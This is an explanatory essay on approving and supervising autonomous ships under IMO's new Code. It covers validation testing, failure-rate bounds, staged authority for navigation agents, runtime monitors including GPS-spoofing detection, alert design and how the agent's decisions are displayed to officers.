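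The stronger objections concern the standard those numbers have to meet. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) says autonomous ships should be as safe as people expect a conventional ship to be. But conventional ships range from well-run new vessels to neglected old ones. According to Waters, what "as safe" means is one of the questions left for the experience-building phase. Penningtons Manches Cooper expects flag states to interpret the Code differently, so a ship approved by one country could fail an inspection in another's port.

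Waters also considers what happens legally when a ship leaves its limits. Operationally, the Code has the ship enter a fallback state. It doesn't specify whether the ship is still seaworthy, whether its insurance still applies, who pays to certify it again after an upgrade, or whether the owner may refuse a customer's order to sail somewhere outside the limits. Owners can settle some of these questions by contract, for instance by copying the limits into the customer's hire agreement.

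In *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, Friedman (2026) argues that the draft Code contradicts itself by defining autonomy as the absence of human involvement while requiring human oversight. The adopted definition weakens this objection, because a person can stand ready to intervene without determining what the equipment does. Friedman also finds it unclear whether software ashore could operate a ship remotely. The adopted text still doesn't say so directly, but it allows both human and software agents to be remote, which suggests that software ashore could operate a ship.

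The Code doesn't settle who is liable when something goes wrong. In *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, da Luz identifies the more precise danger as a "capability gap", in which a person is responsible but lacks the information, time or authority to act. The Alder's master was in that position from 03:05, still responsible for the ship but unable to see or steer it. An envelope can't remove this gap, but it can limit how long the gap lasts and what the ship does in the meantime.

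da Luz wants the experience-building phase to examine near misses and failed interventions instead of just counting voyages without accidents. Near misses that happen inside an envelope would be especially useful. A ship that enters its fallback state in thick fog may simply be respecting a well-chosen limit, whereas one that nearly hits a fishing boat with every reading in range shows that somebody drew the limit in the wrong place or left a condition out.

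## How can tests show where its competence really ends?

Tests can show conditions in which an agent fails, and they can put an upper limit on how often it fails in conditions like the ones tested. They can't prove that the written boundary is right everywhere, because no company can test more than a small fraction of the conditions a ship might meet.

IMO's Code distinguishes verification from validation. Verification tests whether the ship and its systems meet their technical requirements at a given stage of development. Validation tests whether they are effective, dependable and safe in real operation, including abnormal and adverse conditions. An agent can pass verification and still fail validation. For example, an agent that detects boats longer than five metres, as its specification requires, may still run down a kayak. Only validation can show whether the specified limits of the agent's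 competence match the actual ones.

### From single parts to the open sea

The 7-knot fog limit in the earlier example is based on the assumptions that the radar detects a small wooden boat at one nautical mile and that the ship then needs six minutes to get clear. A component test checks the first assumption, for instance by towing such a boat past the radar many times in different wave conditions. An integration test connects the radar, the decision software and the steering, and checks whether six minutes is enough.

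At 7 knots the ship covers 0.7 nautical miles in six minutes, so the radar has to detect the boat at that distance or more nearly every time. An average detection range of one mile isn't enough. If the radar detects the boat at only 0.6 miles on one pass in 20, the agent is beyond its actual boundary on that pass, even though every condition is within the specified boundary.

Failures may also come from interactions between subsystems that each function correctly, as Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) note in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*. They use co-simulation, in which each supplier provides a sealed software model of its own part and a central program passes data between the models. Suppliers can keep their code secret, but the tester sees only what goes into and comes out of each part.

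Simulation also lets a company test dangerous encounters without endangering anyone. *A Robust Simulation Framework for Verification and Validation of Autonomous Maritime Navigation* (2026) uses the 22 Imazu scenarios, a standard set of encounters with a high risk of collision. It adds weather that degrades the sensors, and seabed depths that restrict where the ship can go. Its measures include the minimum passing distance and the errors in speed and heading. A standard set lets companies compare agents, but designers know the scenarios in advance and may tune an agent to them.

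Testers therefore need other encounters too, and *From Vessel Trajectories to Safety-Critical Encounter Scenarios* (2026) reviews several ways to get them. Templates based on COLREG are easy to repeat and interpret, but vary only as much as their designer allows. AIS tracks show what real ships did, but leave out boats without transmitters. Generative models can produce encounters that nobody has recorded, but someone then has to judge whether they are realistic.

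Simulated tests are only as good as their models. If the simulated radar is programmed to detect every wooden boat at one mile, a million runs won't reveal the pass at 0.6 miles. Sea trials with a crew aboard include real waves, real radar echoes and people who steer oddly. But a trial crew can stage only a few encounters a day, and it can't responsibly stage the worst ones. It helps to repeat those few encounters in the simulator and compare the passing distances, because this tests the simulator as well as the ship.

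### Approval in five steps

IMO's Code puts these tests in the third of five approval steps:

1. The company develops a preliminary design.
2. The flag state approves the preliminary design.
3. The company tests the ship and its systems, by simulation and other methods.
4. The flag state gives final approval.
5. The ship operates.

The steps may overlap. The flag state approves the verification and validation plan at step 2 and agrees the evaluation criteria with the company. This is a useful protection, because a company that has to name its tests and pass marks beforehand can't easily choose flattering ones afterwards.

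During step 3, the ship can start work under a provisional certificate, which covers only a period and an area that the flag state specifies. The flag state may issue it before the full-scale tests if the individual systems have passed their own tests and the flag state has accepted any simulation results. The ship should also have extra safeguards during the tests, such as a different mode of operation from the final design. For example, a ship meant to sail with an empty bridge might keep officers there.

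Those safeguards make the trial less informative. An officer who takes over early in every awkward encounter keeps the ship safe, but nobody finds out whether the agent would have coped. The record should therefore include each takeover, and engineers should afterwards simulate what the agent would have done next.

After approval, annual surveys should include tests of the ship's autonomous functions, as appropriate, and an inspection of its operational records. If a change to the assumptions, systems or equipment alters the concept of operations, the company should repeat the affected part of the risk assessment. The Code gives the example of a remote operations centre that has approval to control one ship and takes on a second. With the same software, the agent is as capable as before, but its human supervisor now has two ships to watch, so the flag state may need to review the original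 assumptions.

Software updates that may affect a system's compatibility, security or stability can also require a new survey, as can repairs after a serious failure. However, retraining the software that recognises boats could move the actual boundary of the agent's competence without triggering a new risk assessment. The company should re-evaluate the concept of operations after any software change, but if it concluded in good faith that the document was still accurate, the rule on risk assessments would not require a new assessment.

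### What a clean record proves

A company will often want to argue from a run of encounters without a failure. Suppose the agent's true failure rate is p per encounter. If encounters are independent, the chance of getting through n of them without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean run would have only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.00. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

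p ≈ 3 / n

After 300 clean encounters, the bound is about 1 per cent. To bring it down to 1 in 10,000, the agent needs about 30,000 clean encounters, and more if it fails along the way:

| Failures seen | Upper bound | Encounters needed for 1 per cent | Encounters needed for 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 / n | 300 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7 / n | 470 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3 / n | 630 | 63,000 |

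A ship that meets ten vessels a day would need about eight years to collect 30,000 encounters. A fleet of 100 such ships would need a month.

A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 may be tolerable if a failure means passing slightly closer than planned, but if it means a collision, that fleet would have one every ten days. The bound is not an estimate of the true rate. An agent with 300 clean encounters may be far better than 99 per cent reliable, but 300 encounters are too few to show it.

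The calculation assumes that the encounters are representative, but a sample can easily miss rare situations. If one encounter in 1,000 involves an unlit fishing boat and the agent fails every time, there is a 74 per cent chance that 300 encounters include no such boat. The 1 per cent bound would still be correct, since the overall failure rate is only 0.1 per cent. But it describes average traffic, and an officer approaching a fishing fleet at night needs to know the failure rate for fishing boats. Similarly, if only three of the 300 encounters took place in fog, the upper bound on the failure rate in fog is 63 per cent (from the exact formula, as 3/n doesn't work for such small numbers).

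Encounters may also depend on one another. Thirty encounters in one night share weather, sensors and often the same ferries. In the extreme case, where all the encounters in a night succeed or fail together, 300 encounters over ten nights count as only ten independent trials, and the bound rises from 1 per cent to 26 per cent. Repeating an identical scenario 1,000 times in a simulator has the same weakness.

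Software updates are harder to handle because, strictly speaking, the clean record applies only to the old version. If a supplier updates the agent every 90 days, a ship with ten encounters a day gets 900 before the next update. Completing them all without a failure would give an upper bound of 0.33 per cent on the failure rate. About 33 ships would have to run the same version to lower the bound to 1 in 10,000 in that time.

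Discarding the agent's whole record after every small correction would be too strict. The company can replay recorded encounters to the new version and examine every case where it chooses differently. If it chooses the same action each time, much of the old record still counts. If it turns earlier than the old version did, the replay is less useful, because the other ships in a recording can't react to the new turn.

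### Searching for failures

Waiting for failures is slow, so Sitorus and colleagues trained a program to find them. Through reinforcement learning, which means trial and error with a numerical reward, the program learned to steer two other ships towards a simulated ship with a collision-avoidance system. It could give each of those two ships up to five new waypoints, and the angle it chose was limited to 30 degrees. The reward was higher for courses that would intercept the ship with the system and lower for abrupt changes, because a test is of little use if the other vessels behave unrealistically.

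After ten million training steps on 100 traffic situations, the program caused a collision with the ship under test in 68 of them. Because the program was trying to cause collisions, this rate does not indicate how often the system would fail at sea.

The number of collisions found also depends on the search method, not only on the collision-avoidance system. Two other learning methods, which lacked the first one's memory of earlier observations, caused collisions in 58 and 54 of the situations when tested against the same system. A company that used only the weakest method would have found 14 fewer failures than with the first. A search may therefore find no failures because the agent is good or because the search is poor.

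Sitorus and colleagues distinguish three tasks: finding a failure, which they call falsification, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. The third requires a model of how often each disturbance occurs. Suppose the search finds that the agent fails when two ships turn towards it within a minute of each other. The company might accept the risk if this happens once in 100,000 encounters on the planned route, but if local fishing boats do it every evening, the company should change the agent or keep it out of those waters.

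A search is clearly better than a clean record for locating the boundary. A company that examined the 68 collisions might find that most involved ships approaching from both sides, and could then add that condition to the design domain. Because some collisions may have been unavoidable, the company should also check which ones a good officer could have avoided, perhaps by giving officers the same situations in a bridge simulator.

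The search can also be repeated after an update, because the researchers built their simulation to accept other versions of the collision-avoidance system. The clean record is weaker evidence once the software changes, and repeating the search makes up for part of that loss.

### Watchkeeping assistants and an unmanned bridge

Ships in service could supply far more encounters than trials do, but little of what companies have published concerns an agent's limits. According to *AI Navigation's Advocates Put a Premium on Human Skill* (The Maritime Executive, September 2026), real-world test data suggest that AI watchkeeping assistants reduce the risk of collision in difficult situations. The article includes no figures and doesn't identify the tests.

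It quotes Yarden Gross, chief executive of Orca AI, which sells such an assistant, and Torsten Pedersen, who took Orca's system from small trials to 100 ships at the shipping company Seaspan. Pedersen now manages the ships that the container line CMA CGM owns. At Seaspan, his team used the system's data to analyse how captains manoeuvred when arriving and departing, gave them feedback, and reportedly saw immediate improvements in safety.

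That may well be true, but it is evidence about captains who receive feedback, and it doesn't show which boats the assistant failed to detect or in what weather. Pedersen himself doesn't expect to see unmanned ships in his lifetime, except in trials. A fleet of 100 ships could quickly produce the 30,000 encounters, but someone without a stake in the product would have to check what the assistant had missed.

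In June 2026 the South Korean company Avikus, its parent HD Hyundai, Polaris Shipping and the classification society ABS launched a study of a "conditional unmanned bridge", as reported in The Maritime Executive's *Polaris Evaluates "Unmanned Bridge" for Open-Ocean Navigation*. The test case is an ore carrier of 325,000 deadweight tonnes that spends much of its time on the open ocean. Polaris will decide where the boundary between a manned and an unmanned bridge should lie, based on the ship's operational data and how quickly the crew can respond. Avikus will set the technical requirements, and ABS will evaluate safety and compliance with IMO's Code.

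The announcement describes a plan and contains no results. Polaris's data can show how often the ship meets heavy traffic or bad weather, but not how well the agent would handle them.

The open ocean is a sensible place to start because there is little to hit, but this also makes evidence slow to gather. With one encounter a day, a single ship would need more than eight years to collect 3,000, and even then the bound would be only 1 in 1,000. Simulation and trials in busier waters would have to supply the rest of the evidence, but results from a busy strait may not apply to a crew asleep in mid-ocean when the agent calls.

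### The ferries at Lavik–Oppedal

The ferry operator Fjord1 (2024) announced a contract to run four ferries on the busy Norwegian fjord crossing between Lavik and Oppedal from 2026 to 2034. The contract lists 23 functions to automate from 2027, which together would let the ferries run the route by themselves. A control centre ashore would monitor them and could steer them remotely.

Shippax's *Fjord1 to begin operations on busy E39 corridor* (2026) reported on 28 August that the Turkish shipyard would not deliver the new ferries in time for the start of the contract on 1 September. Four existing ferries would cover the route for the first months. Fjord1 expected the new ones during the autumn and planned to put them into service one at a time, after testing. The trade article *New milestone for autonomous ferries in full-scale operation* had described their delivery as complete, but it was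 reporting the launch of the last two hulls.

Even a new ferry that entered service this autumn would not yet navigate autonomously. The plan in Workboat365 schedules automatic crossing and docking for 2027 and autonomous navigation for 2028. Neither Fjord1's announcement nor Shippax's report gives a crew number for the new ferries. Norwegian rules require every ship to have a safety crew with specified positions and qualifications, according to *Forprosjekt*, a summary by the Norwegian research institute Fafo. The existing ferries therefore can't sail without one.

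IMO's Code doesn't cover passenger ships, but the approval process for these ferries follows the same older IMO guidelines that the Code's process is based on. The tender rules, *Drift av riksvegferjesambandet E39 Lavik ‐ Oppedal* (2024), from the Norwegian Public Roads Administration (Statens vegvesen), required evidence in stages. Bidders first needed a concept of operations, a preliminary identification of hazards, and documents on their approach to safety, design and maintenance. They needed approval of the preliminary design by the time they made their final offers. The full hazard identification and an analysis of how each part could fail would come after the winner had signed the contract.

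Statens vegvesen weighted price at 60 per cent, automation at 30 per cent and feasibility at 10 per cent when choosing the winning bid. Bidders therefore earned credit for automation years before anyone could test it on the crossing. The contract also has an annex on sanctions connected with automation. These terms help to get new technology built, and the Norwegian Maritime Authority still has to approve the result. But they also give the operator a reason to want each function approved on schedule, whatever the tests show.

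### Granting authority in stages

When evidence of an agent's competence is uncertain, the safest approach is to let it do more gradually, as its record justifies. Norwegian ferries have moved towards this approach. When the ferry Bastø Fosen VI made its first automatic crossing with passengers in 2020, its anti-collision system had not yet been fitted or tested. Kongsberg, which supplied the technology, said that the crew would stay on the bridge as autonomy increased and would regularly make crossings under manual control to keep up their skills.

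A company could divide the process into four stages:

| Stage | What the agent does | Evidence for promotion | Grounds for demotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Records what it would do, without showing the crew | Few serious errors over many encounters, including difficult ones | Already the lowest stage, so the company repairs or removes it |
| Advice | Suggests actions while the officer steers | Officers accept its sound advice and reject the rest | It misses vessels or gives unsound advice more often than agreed |
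| Action with approval | Carries out a manoeuvre once the officer accepts it | The ship moves as planned, and officers have time to judge | Officers approve without checking, or proposals come too late |
| Supervised action | Acts unless the officer stops it | A continuing record supports staying at this stage | A serious error, or repeated takeovers in similar conditions |

Silent running is a safe way to collect data on encounters with other ships, since the agent can't endanger the ship or influence the officer's choices. Reviewers should examine every case in which the two disagree, without assuming that the officer was right. The main limitation is that other ships respond to the officer's manoeuvre, so nobody sees how the encounter would have developed if the ship had made the agent's manoeuvre instead. Reviewers can first observe this when officers follow the agent's advice.

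The middle stages test the people as much as the agent, so reviewers should count how often officers accept bad advice separately from how often they reject good advice, as in signal detection theory. A company could also include deliberately bad advice in simulator sessions, where it can do no harm.

An agent should move through the stages separately for each function and each set of conditions. It might avoid collisions under supervision in open water by day, only advise near fishing grounds, and run silently in fog until it has enough experience there. After an update that changes how it recognises boats, it would return to silent running wherever recognition matters, though testing it on replayed encounters could shorten that period. It would also move back a stage when given new sensors or a new route, until tests showed that the old evidence still applied.

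The company's rule for demoting an agent should allow for bad luck. Suppose the company tolerates one serious error in 1,000 encounters. An agent that just meets this standard has about a 10 per cent chance of making at least one error in its first 100 encounters after promotion, so one error is weak evidence that it falls short. Two or more errors would be strong evidence, because such an agent would have only about a 0.5 per cent chance of making that many. If an error could have killed someone, the company should still demote the agent after the first one, at least until engineers understand the cause.

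The company should write these triggers into the verification and validation plan before the trials begin. An operator that has promised its customer an autonomous ferry by a certain date will find it hard to set a strict rule after the first error.

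## How can a limit be noticed during a voyage?

A ship's systems can easily detect when a condition that instruments measure, such as wind speed, passes a limit, but they may have no way to detect that the agent has mistaken a boat for a wave. IMO's Code doesn't prescribe how a system should detect that it has left its design domain. Designers can combine several methods, from simply comparing a measurement with a written limit to using software that estimates whether the agent is likely to be wrong.

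### Measured limits

The simplest monitor compares a reading with a number. The Alder, the invented container ship with a wind limit of 30 knots, needs only a wind gauge and a line of software to detect that it has crossed that limit. It can check its position against the approved route in much the same way, and check its link to shore by timing the replies. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, point out that engineers can verify and certify rule-based monitors like these. Their tests concern aircraft that use cameras to find the runway, but ships need the same kinds of monitor.

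Even a wind limit takes some judgement. Gusts around 30 knots could switch an alert on and off all night, so the designer might use a ten-minute average. But if the wind then jumps from 20 to 35 knots, the average takes nearly seven minutes to pass 30.

A monitor also covers only what its instrument measures. A visibility sensor measures the air around the ship, not the fog bank two miles ahead. A limit of eight ships within six miles depends on a count that leaves out any boat the agent has failed to detect, so the monitor fails for the same reason as the agent.

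### Faulty and disagreeing sensors

Health checks test whether the equipment works, for instance whether the radar is transmitting or the camera is still delivering new images. They catch a dead sensor but can miss one that runs normally and delivers bad data, such as a camera that sends its images on time but has salt on its lens.

Comparing sensors catches some of these faults. If the chart shows 80 metres of water at the GPS position and the echo sounder measures 12, something is wrong. The comparison doesn't show which source to believe, so the ship needs a third, such as the radar distance to a headland. Comparing also fails when the sources share a fault, as on the Royal Majesty.

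Sensors can also disagree when nothing is wrong. A camera may pick up a wooden boat that barely registers on radar. If the monitor treated every mismatch as a fault, it would raise an alert whenever the camera made up for the radar's weakness.

### Estimates of uncertainty

A perception model, the software that picks out boats in sensor data, usually gives each detection a confidence score between 0 and 1. The designer can have the ship call an officer when an important score is low. But the score can be read as a probability only if, for example, about 90 of every 100 detections scored 0.9 are real boats, and neural networks are often overconfident when they are wrong.

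Dario and colleagues list three ways to estimate uncertainty without relying on that score:

- **Ensembles:** engineers train several models and treat disagreement between them as uncertainty.
- **Monte Carlo dropout:** one model processes the same image several times with different parts randomly switched off, and the spread of its answers indicates uncertainty.
- **Conformal prediction:** engineers use labelled examples to work out how wide a range of answers must be to contain the right one at a chosen rate, such as 95 per cent.

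Models trained on the same images can agree on the same mistake, so an ensemble may look certain when it shouldn't. The 95 per cent in conformal prediction is normally an average over inputs that resemble the examples, so a model could achieve 95 per cent overall while doing badly on kayaks. If the model misses a boat altogether, there may be no detection to attach uncertainty to.

In 2024 the Norwegian research institute SINTEF wrote in *Autonomous ships are on the horizon* that no system was in place to judge how certain a ship's AI was. It suggested that operators ashore could take over when uncertainty was high. Researchers have since been working on this problem. *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility*, a 2026 review, cites an "uncertainty-aware" detector for autonomous surface vehicles.

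### Unfamiliar inputs

Another kind of monitor checks whether an input resembles the model's training data. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images that has to work at night. An input can also be unfamiliar inside the design domain if the training data hardly covers it. Their example is a rare traffic sign, and at sea it could be an unusual fishing boat. Conditions at sea also vary, and *Decentralized Multi-Robot Obstacle Detection and Tracking in a Maritime Scenario* (2026), which concerns images from drones, mentions reflections, haze, glare and wakes.

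Written limits and training data can differ. Dario and colleagues found that only about 64 per cent of their 12,212 training images met the position and angle limits for their landing system, and they removed the rest. Limits that extend beyond the training data are more dangerous, because an agent would then be allowed to work in conditions it had never learned about.

Their monitor for unfamiliar images measures brightness, colour saturation, the amount of edge detail, and entropy (roughly, how varied the image is). It rejects an image if any of these is extreme compared with the training images. If each check independently rejected 1 per cent of ordinary images, the four together would reject nearly 4 per cent. The monitor would still accept an image in which a grey kayak looks like a wave if all four measurements were ordinary.

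In *Digital Twin-based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Autonomous Vessels*, Isaku, Sartaj and Ali (2025) monitored a vessel's motion instead of its camera images. One neural network used the past 60 seconds of data to predict the next 60. A second network, trained only on normal voyages, reconstructed that prediction, and a large error meant that the motion was unfamiliar. In one test, the researchers used 20 simulated routes per vessel for training and added random position errors to another ten for two minutes at a time.

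With the threshold set to catch 95 per cent of abnormal states, the monitor wrongly flagged 8 to 17 per cent of normal states for a cargo ship, depending on the size of the position errors, and 2 to 4 per cent for a small uncrewed surface craft. The cargo ship's result looks better when measured by AUROC, the chance that a random abnormal state scores higher than a random normal one, which was 94 to 97 per cent, but an officer would still have to deal with all the false alarms.

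In a separate test of steering faults, false alarms became more common when the two cargo ship models turned sharply, because sharp turns resemble faults. This is a weakness because a ship may turn sharply to avoid a collision. The researchers could find the threshold that caught 95 per cent of the errors because they knew when they had added them. A company with data from real voyages would seldom know when errors had occurred.

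An unfamiliar input isn't necessarily a dangerous one, either. A model may recognise a strange boat correctly and then miss an ordinary one.

### Confidently wrong

A failure is hardest to notice when the agent is certain but wrong and every listed condition is met. Spoofing can cause this by replacing the GPS signal with a counterfeit, so that the receiver keeps working but gives a false position. Jamming is fairly easy to detect because it drowns out the signal and the receiver loses its position. *AIS-Based Maritime GNSS RFI Monitoring With Multi-Vessel Coherence and Communication-Integrity Artifact Mitigation* (2026) also distinguishes jamming from spoofing.

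Suppose somebody spoofs the Alder's GPS on a clear, calm night. Wind, visibility, traffic and the link are all within their limits, and the receiver passes its health check. The monitor that checks whether the ship is on its approved route uses the false position too, so it detects no deviation while the ship heads for a shoal.

Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026) report in *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* that the container ship MSC Antonia ran aground in the Red Sea in May 2025 after a spoofing incident and was stuck for more than five weeks. They searched for such interference in AIS broadcasts from more than 367,000 vessels between late November 2024 and early February 2025. Their software predicted each vessel's next position from its earlier movement and flagged any reported position that was over 5 kilometres from the prediction, implied a speed above 60 knots or lay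 on land. It then looked for places where many vessels had flagged positions at the same time.

The search found 31 zones, at least 22 of them with strong evidence of spoofing. In one zone, the software had detected in January 2025 the same pattern that later affected the MSC Antonia there. Before departure, a company could use a map of such zones to exclude known spoofing areas from the ship's operational envelope, unless the ship can find its position without satellites.

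The true error rates are unknown because nobody has an independent record of where all these vessels were. In 22 busy ports with no reported spoofing, the software flagged at most 1 per cent of vessels, and fewer than 0.1 per cent in most of the ports. Winkel, Willems and colleagues (2026), in *SeaSpoofFinder*, also looked for position jumps shared by several ships, and found that data gaps and other ordinary artefacts could still pass their filters in dense traffic.

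Raymaker and colleagues' method misses shifts of less than 5 kilometres, episodes shorter than 30 minutes and interference with a single ship. These limits are reasonable for mapping spoofing worldwide, but a ship needs a faster warning, since at 15 knots it covers 7.5 nautical miles in half an hour. Such software could also miss a slow drift like the Royal Majesty's, because it involves no sudden jump.

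The best protection on board is a source of data that a counterfeit satellite signal can't affect, such as the depth, the radar distance to the coast, or inertial sensors, which track the ship's movement from its acceleration and rotation. *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) describes a monitor that adds up small discrepancies between satellite and inertial data to reveal a slow drift. That paper concerns road vehicles, and a ship far from land may need to rely on its inertial sensors for much longer.

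Comparing radar with AIS reveals only some false positions. If several ships' receivers report the same false position, AIS shows the ships in one place while radar shows them miles apart. But if a counterfeit signal shifts every ship's reported position by the same distance in the same direction, AIS and radar still agree on the ships' relative positions. Only a comparison with something fixed, such as the coast or the seabed, then reveals the error.

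*Developing Human-Autonomy Teaming Strategies for Maritime Cyber Security Resilience* (Palbar Misas, Tam and Jones, 2025) reports interviews about remote and autonomous ships with 76 people in 16 countries, including former mariners, technology suppliers and 12 cadets. Interviewees named satellite spoofing and jamming more often than other cyber incidents. This is weak evidence that such attacks are the most likely, because the interview question included GPS spoofing as an example.

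Their suggestions included backup instruments, combining data from several sensors, new alerts for cyber incidents, and training in how to tell an attack from an ordinary failure. The training is important because attacks and failures need different responses. Switching to a second GPS receiver solves the problem if the first has broken, but during a spoofing attack the second will probably pick up the same counterfeit signal. The study collected opinions and didn't test the remedies. Under the Code, a ship should have means to detect "cyber intrusion or interference", which presumably covers spoofing, but the Code sets no detection rate.

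Other instruments can reveal a false position, but when an agent wrongly decides that a faint echo is a wave, there may be no second source to consult. Dario and colleagues describe monitors that check for odd patterns inside the model or in its output, such as an object that vanishes from one image to the next. These monitors could flag a boat that the agent detects and then loses, but probably not one that it consistently mistakes for a wave.

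### Why most alarms can be false

Even a good monitor can produce mostly false alarms if the ship rarely leaves its limits. Suppose a ship sails for 1,000 hours and is truly outside its limits for 2 of them. Its monitor makes one check an hour, catches 90 per cent of the hours outside and falsely alarms in 1 per cent of the others:

| | Outside the limits | Within the limits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
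| Hours | 2 | 998 | 1,000 |
| Alarm | 1.8 | 10.0 | 11.8 |
| No alarm | 0.2 | 988.0 | 988.2 |

About 15 per cent of the alarms are true (1.8 of 11.8). In Guo and Yang's model of trust, an officer's trust in the alarm would settle at 0.15 if she gave true and false alarms equal weight. If each false alarm counted eight times as much as a true one, her trust would settle at 0.02.

Any single alarm is probably false, but she would be wrong to ignore it, because the chance that the ship is outside its limits has risen from 0.2 per cent to 15 per cent. Checking every alarm also takes little of her time when there is only one every three and a half days. But with 20 such monitors to attend to, on one ship or spread over several, she would get an alarm about every four hours, and most would still be false.

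The share of true alarms changes greatly with the circumstances. In the table below, each row changes the original example in one respect, except that the last row uses the lowest false-alarm rate from Isaku and colleagues' simulated cargo ship, together with their detection rate:

| Situation in 1,000 hours | True alarms | False alarms | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1.8 | 10 | 15% |
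| 100 hours outside the limits instead of 2 | 90 | 9 | 91% |
| Alarm only if two independent monitors agree | 1.6 | 0.1 | 94% |
| 95% caught, 8% false-alarm rate | 1.9 | 80 | 2% |

An officer who learned to distrust the alarm on a clear-weather route would therefore be wrong to distrust it on a foggy one. Requiring two monitors to agree nearly doubles the time missed, because the pair catches only 81 per cent of the hours outside the limits. Real monitors are also seldom independent, since the same fog or glare can mislead both.

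A supplier's false-alarm rate means little unless it is given per unit of time. If the monitor made an independent check every minute instead of every hour, a 1 per cent rate would produce about 600 false alarms in the same voyage.

### The Code's rules for alerts

The Code's chapter on alerts deals with how to present them more than how accurate they should be. It builds on IMO's existing standard for bridge alerts, and adds examples specific to autonomous ships. These include alerts when:

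- a critical system has left its design domain or is about to
- the ship enters a fallback state or recognises that it needs to
- the ship has left its operational envelope and can't enter a fallback state
- an equipment failure affects the ship's functions or significantly raises the risk, for instance by removing a backup
- the remote operations centre itself has a fault, such as a power failure.

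Where practical, one situation should produce no more than one alert. When fog reached the Alder, the visibility sensor, the camera check and the perception model could each have triggered an alert, and the master would have had to work out that all three had the same cause. The alert should also give the master enough information to understand the consequences and decide what to do. It might read: "Fog: cameras unreliable. Slowing to 7 knots. Ship will stop the voyage if the link fails for 30 seconds."

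The system should keep the number of alerts low, especially high-priority ones. The master should always receive alerts, but only the operator in charge of the task should be able to acknowledge or silence them. Other relevant workstations should show what that operator has done. This should prevent two people from each assuming that the other has dealt with a problem, as long as it's clear who is in charge.

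A centre that handles several ships should be able to sort alerts by ship and pass some of them to another workstation. An abnormal situation that affects more than one ship should count as an alarm. This rule works well for spoofing, because a position jump that could be a broken receiver on one ship points to interference when it happens on three ships in the same area at once.

These rules are sensible, but a monitor could meet all of them even if 98 per cent of its alarms were false. The chapter sets no maximum rate of false alarms. It would help if the flag state and the company agreed one for each function, along with a minimum detection rate, because either rate is easy to improve by making the other worse.

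### How early to warn

The chapter on alerts doesn't specify how long before a limit the warning should come. For some limits, the ship can calculate when it will reach them. If it is six nautical miles from the edge of its approved area and sailing straight towards it at 12 knots, it will cross the edge in half an hour. The warning should come early enough for the operator to understand the situation and act, and how long that takes depends on the person and the task.

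An earlier warning is usually less reliable, because conditions may improve before the ship reaches the limit. The Alder's cameras need two miles of visibility. Suppose visibility falls to four miles on 100 occasions. On 40 of these it falls further to two and a half miles, and on 20 of those 40 it falls below two. A warning at four miles would be right 20 per cent of the time, while a warning at two and a half miles would be right 50 per cent of the time but leave less time to prepare.

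The company can combine these options. The ship could show a silent notice at four miles, which the officer can read when she has a moment, and sound an alert at two and a half. If fog is forecast, she could also plan to be on the bridge before either. An unnecessary notice does little harm, but she would soon learn to silence a loud alarm that was wrong four times out of five.

Some limits can be reached without warning, as when a radar fails suddenly or a spoofed position jumps in a second. For these, the useful early alert is that a backup has been lost. If the Alder's second radar fails, the ship's navigation is still unaffected, but the officer should know that one more failure could leave her with much less time to respond.

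## What should the agent show and explain?

An agent should first show the officer what it is about to do. It should then let her see which vessels it has taken into account, why it chose the manoeuvre and what it is unsure of. This information helps officers understand the agent, but there is much less evidence that it helps them catch its mistakes.

Researchers use two overlapping terms, "transparency" and "explainability", for what an agent shows and explains. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (Jose, Madsen and colleagues, 2026) uses "transparency" for information about what a system perceives and does, and "explainability" for information about the objectives and decisions behind its actions. Other researchers use "transparency" for both.

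### One display, layer by layer

Suppose the Alder, the invented container ship, is heading north at 13 knots on a clear night. A ferry three miles ahead and three miles to the right is heading west at the same speed. If neither turns, they will collide in about 14 minutes. COLREG requires the Alder to keep out of the way, and its agent proposes turning 30 degrees to starboard. The officer supervising from ashore could have a display with five layers:

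| Layer | Her question | What the display shows |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | What will the ship do? | "Give way: turn 30° to starboard", with the new track |
| Judgement | Why? | The ferry in red, marked as crossing from starboard |
| Perception | What has the agent detected? | A circle around each detected vessel, and the state of each sensor |
| Projection | What will happen next? | The ferry passes ahead at 1.1 miles in 11 minutes |
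| Certainty | How sure is it? | "Echo 2 miles to starboard: boat or wave?" |

The first three layers follow a design in *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2023). The design uses a model in which a system acquires information, analyses it, makes a decision and carries it out. The display starts with the decision and works backwards, because a supervisor probably wants to know first whether the system can avoid the collision.

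The first layer draws the ship's track for the next 18 minutes in six-minute steps. In the example, it also announces a 12-degree turn and shows "GW" for "give way". The second layer uses red for the ship on a collision course and orange for another ship that matters during the manoeuvre. It also marks where the agent's own ship is free to go and lists the factors the system used to choose a safe speed. The third layer identifies every target and reports the state of the sensors.

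Each layer can expose a different mistake. A turn in the wrong direction shows up in the plan. If the agent mistakes crossing the ferry's path for overtaking it, the judgement layer shows the wrong label. If the agent misses a boat, there is no circle around it. This is easy to overlook, because the officer can notice the missing circle only if she has seen the boat herself, for instance on a camera.

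Navigators have asked for something like the projection layer. In *Decision Transparency for Enhanced Human-Machine Collaboration for Autonomous Ships*, Madsen, Brandsæter and Aarset (2023) asked seven deck officer students to supervise eight ships from a simulator. When a ship needed attention, the students had at least a minute before it had to manoeuvre. The display showed only a suggested route. The students thought a working system had produced it, but an experienced navigator had drawn it in advance.

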